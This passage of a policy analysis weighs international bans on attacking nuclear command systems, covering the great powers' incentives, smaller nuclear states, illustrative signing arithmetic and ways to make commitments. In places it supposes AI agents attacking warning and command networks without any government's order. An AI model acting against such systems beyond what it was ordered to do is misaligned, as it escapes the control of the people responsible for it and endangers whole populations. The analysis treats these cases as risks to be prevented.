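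The two governments also assign responsibility for the subject differently. In China, the foreign ministry's arms control department handles both AI and nuclear weapons, according to The Straits Times. In the United States, the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share responsibility. Chinese negotiators could therefore discuss nuclear command and AI together more easily, while the American agencies would first have to agree among themselves.

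Each side also suspects the other's motives. Trump has warned that broad restraints on AI could give China an advantage. Chinese officials see many American technology controls as attempts to stay dominant, and argue that AI safety should not become a pretext for such controls. A ban on attacking particular targets would avoid much of this dispute, because it would not limit anyone's chips, research or models.

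In December, a month after the American, Chinese and Russian leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, the 75 countries that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for these weapons to stay under human control. Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026) reported that the nuclear powers did not attend the meeting. The countries most eager to write rules have no nuclear command systems for those rules to protect or restrain.

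### When signing is worth it

A government considering a ban has to compare the protection it would gain with the option it would lose. Let P be the value of being spared the rival's attacks, C the cost of giving up its own, and B any benefit it gets from its own restraint, such as fewer accidents. If q is the chance that the rival would obey, signing is worthwhile when:

q > (C − B)/P

Suppose P is 10. For a general ban, C might be 7 and B 1, so the government would need to be more than 60% sure that its rival would obey. For the narrow ban, C might be 1 and B 2, so the government would gain from signing even if it expected its rival to cheat every time.

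These numbers are invented and are based on the assumption that the rival would attack without a ban. If deterrence would stop the rival anyway, the ban adds less protection and the government needs more confidence to sign.

### The three largest powers

The United States would give up the most under a general ban, because it has advanced hackers, accurate conventional weapons and a long interest in damage limitation. It would also gain much, since its conventional forces depend on some of the same satellites that carry nuclear orders. But it faces several nuclear-armed rivals. An agreement with China alone would leave it open to Russian intrusions, while a promise to all countries would protect North Korea, against which the case for keeping the option of such attacks is strongest. The United States would probably prefer to deal with one rival at a time.

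Russia's large arsenal makes it less likely to lose its ability to retaliate, but Ukrainian drones have already damaged its early-warning radars. Russia would want a ban to cover physical attacks, probably including those by countries that the United States arms. In return, it would have to stop planning to blind satellites that help NATO shoot down its conventional missiles. Russia told the UN that nuclear uses of AI belong in a wider discussion of strategic stability, so it might demand concessions on other subjects, such as missile defence.

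China may have the most to gain of the three. It has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, so its command system must survive an attack for it to be able to retaliate. This may help explain why Chinese participants in the Carnegie project welcomed a commitment against cyber intrusions while most American participants did not. But in a war over Taiwan, Chinese commanders might want to disable American satellites that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. China's interest in a ban could also weaken as its arsenal grows, because more of its weapons would survive a first strike.

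The countries would also disagree about whether the ban should cover attacks with bombs and missiles. A ban on cyberattacks alone would leave the United States free to strike command posts with conventional weapons, and Russia and China have good reason to fear such strikes. They would find the ban more attractive if it also covered physical attacks, but the Pentagon would find it harder to accept.

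### Countries with smaller arsenals

Britain and France keep most or all of their nuclear weapons on submarines and have little reason to attack Russian command systems on their own. They would give up little under a ban, and it would help protect their links to those submarines. But they explained their UN vote jointly with the United States and would probably be reluctant to sign something Washington opposed.

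Sameer Patil and Rahul Rawat write in the Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) that India must keep pace with both Pakistan and China. They see little sign that India will soon automate nuclear command, and they want it to make its command system more resilient. A mutual pledge with Pakistan alone would not restrain Chinese hackers.

Pakistan has more to gain, because its warning times are very short and India has already struck near its command centres. The two countries could add command centres to the lists of nuclear sites they exchange each January. But Pakistan might not want to confirm where the centres are, and India might not want to give up the ability to threaten bases beside them.

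North Korea would benefit greatly from a ban but is the least likely to get one. Its arsenal is small, Kim Jong Un fears being killed in a first strike, and its law threatens automatic nuclear retaliation. Those are good reasons for other countries to leave its command system alone, but they are also why American and South Korean planners want to be able to disable it. Kim can offer little in return for a ban because his hackers pose much less danger to American nuclear command than the United States poses to his. Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it can't easily ask anyone to spare the system that controls them.

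### Five ways to make a promise

| Route | What it needs | What it could cover | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral pledge | A government that benefits even if nobody follows | Unordered AI attacks | The next leader can withdraw it |
| Parallel statements | Two governments willing to publish similar promises | Unordered AI attacks and notice of incidents | Each can interpret its own words |
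| Two-state agreement | Working contacts and shared definitions | Cyber intrusions into core systems | Other countries remain free to attack |
| Five-power declaration | Consent from all five recognised nuclear powers | A general principle against attacks | The wording may be vague, and four nuclear-armed states are left out |
| Treaty | Agreed targets, some way to judge compliance, and ratification | A general ban, including physical attacks | Negotiations could take years and still fail |

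A unilateral pledge suits the narrow ban because that ban benefits a government whatever its rivals do. For a general ban, a cautious government could promise restraint only while it saw no attack on its own systems, but it might withdraw the promise over an intrusion it had misunderstood.

Governments have used statements to preserve restraint when a treaty was running out. In September 2025, Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep the status quo that New START had set for their strategic weapons, according to Vorontsov's (2025) *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* to the UN. Satellites can help check compliance with such an offer, but not with a similar promise not to attack command networks. Such a promise would therefore work best for attacks that neither side wants.

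A US-China agreement could come out of the new dialogue if the two governments settle what human control means and who answers the incident channel. The agreement would be most useful if they also settled how to investigate an intrusion that might be Russian. Otherwise, the United States could find Russian software in one of its warning networks, blame China, and abandon an agreement that China had obeyed.

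A five-power declaration would fit Russia's argument that nuclear-armed states should discuss these matters first. There is a precedent from January 2022, when the leaders of the five recognised nuclear powers declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Russia invaded Ukraine the following month and then made repeated nuclear threats. The declaration did not forbid either, and a principle broad enough for all five to accept is likely to have the same weakness.

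A treaty would have the most authority, but two-thirds of the US Senate would have to approve it. The United States told the UN in its *Explanation of vote* (2025) that effective verification can help stop one side from gaining an advantage by cheating. Senators who apply that standard to a general ban would ask how anyone could detect hidden access to a launch network, and negotiators have no good answer yet.

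### Shared vulnerability and distrust

Rivals have made agreements before when each could badly hurt the other, and AI gives the nuclear powers another reason to agree. Neither Washington nor Beijing gains from an AI attack that neither government ordered, or from blaming the other for a third party's hacking, even if each would like to be able to disable the other's command system.

Recent diplomacy gives this argument some support. Xi accepted human control over nuclear decisions soon after China stayed out of the Seoul pledge, and the Trump administration repeated the American commitment. In June 2026, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting that military AI could increase the risk of miscalculation and that weapons should remain under human control. Officials who say this in public would find it awkward to defend letting an AI agent choose a missile-warning centre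 as a target.

The opposing argument is that governments respond to vulnerability by repairing their own systems and looking for weaknesses in their rivals'. They might sign a ban because they think they could break it secretly. The public mood between the powers is also poor. In explaining its UN votes, the United States accused China and Russia of failing to engage in "meaningful arms control", and complained that Russia had tested new nuclear-powered weapons while the committee was meeting.

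A promise that is easy to make also does little to reduce distrust. Suppose one government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival would obey a ban. A sincere rival would sign 90% of the time, and a rival that planned to cheat would sign 80% of the time because it would lose nothing by signing. A signature would raise the first government's confidence to only about 53%, below the 60% it needed for the general ban in the earlier example.

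A government could give its rival stronger evidence of sincerity by revealing a flaw it had found in the rival's warning network. The rival could then fix the flaw, and the government would lose the chance to exploit it. If a sincere government would do this 60% of the time and a cheating one 10%, the disclosure would raise the rival's confidence that the government was sincere from 50% to about 86%. Intelligence agencies would hate the idea, and a clever cheat might reveal one flaw while keeping three others secret.

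Distrust is a much weaker objection to the narrow ban than to a general one, because the narrow ban could prevent accidents even if neither side believed the other. A general ban makes a country safer only if its rival's leaders refrain from attacking even when they have the most to gain from breaking their word.
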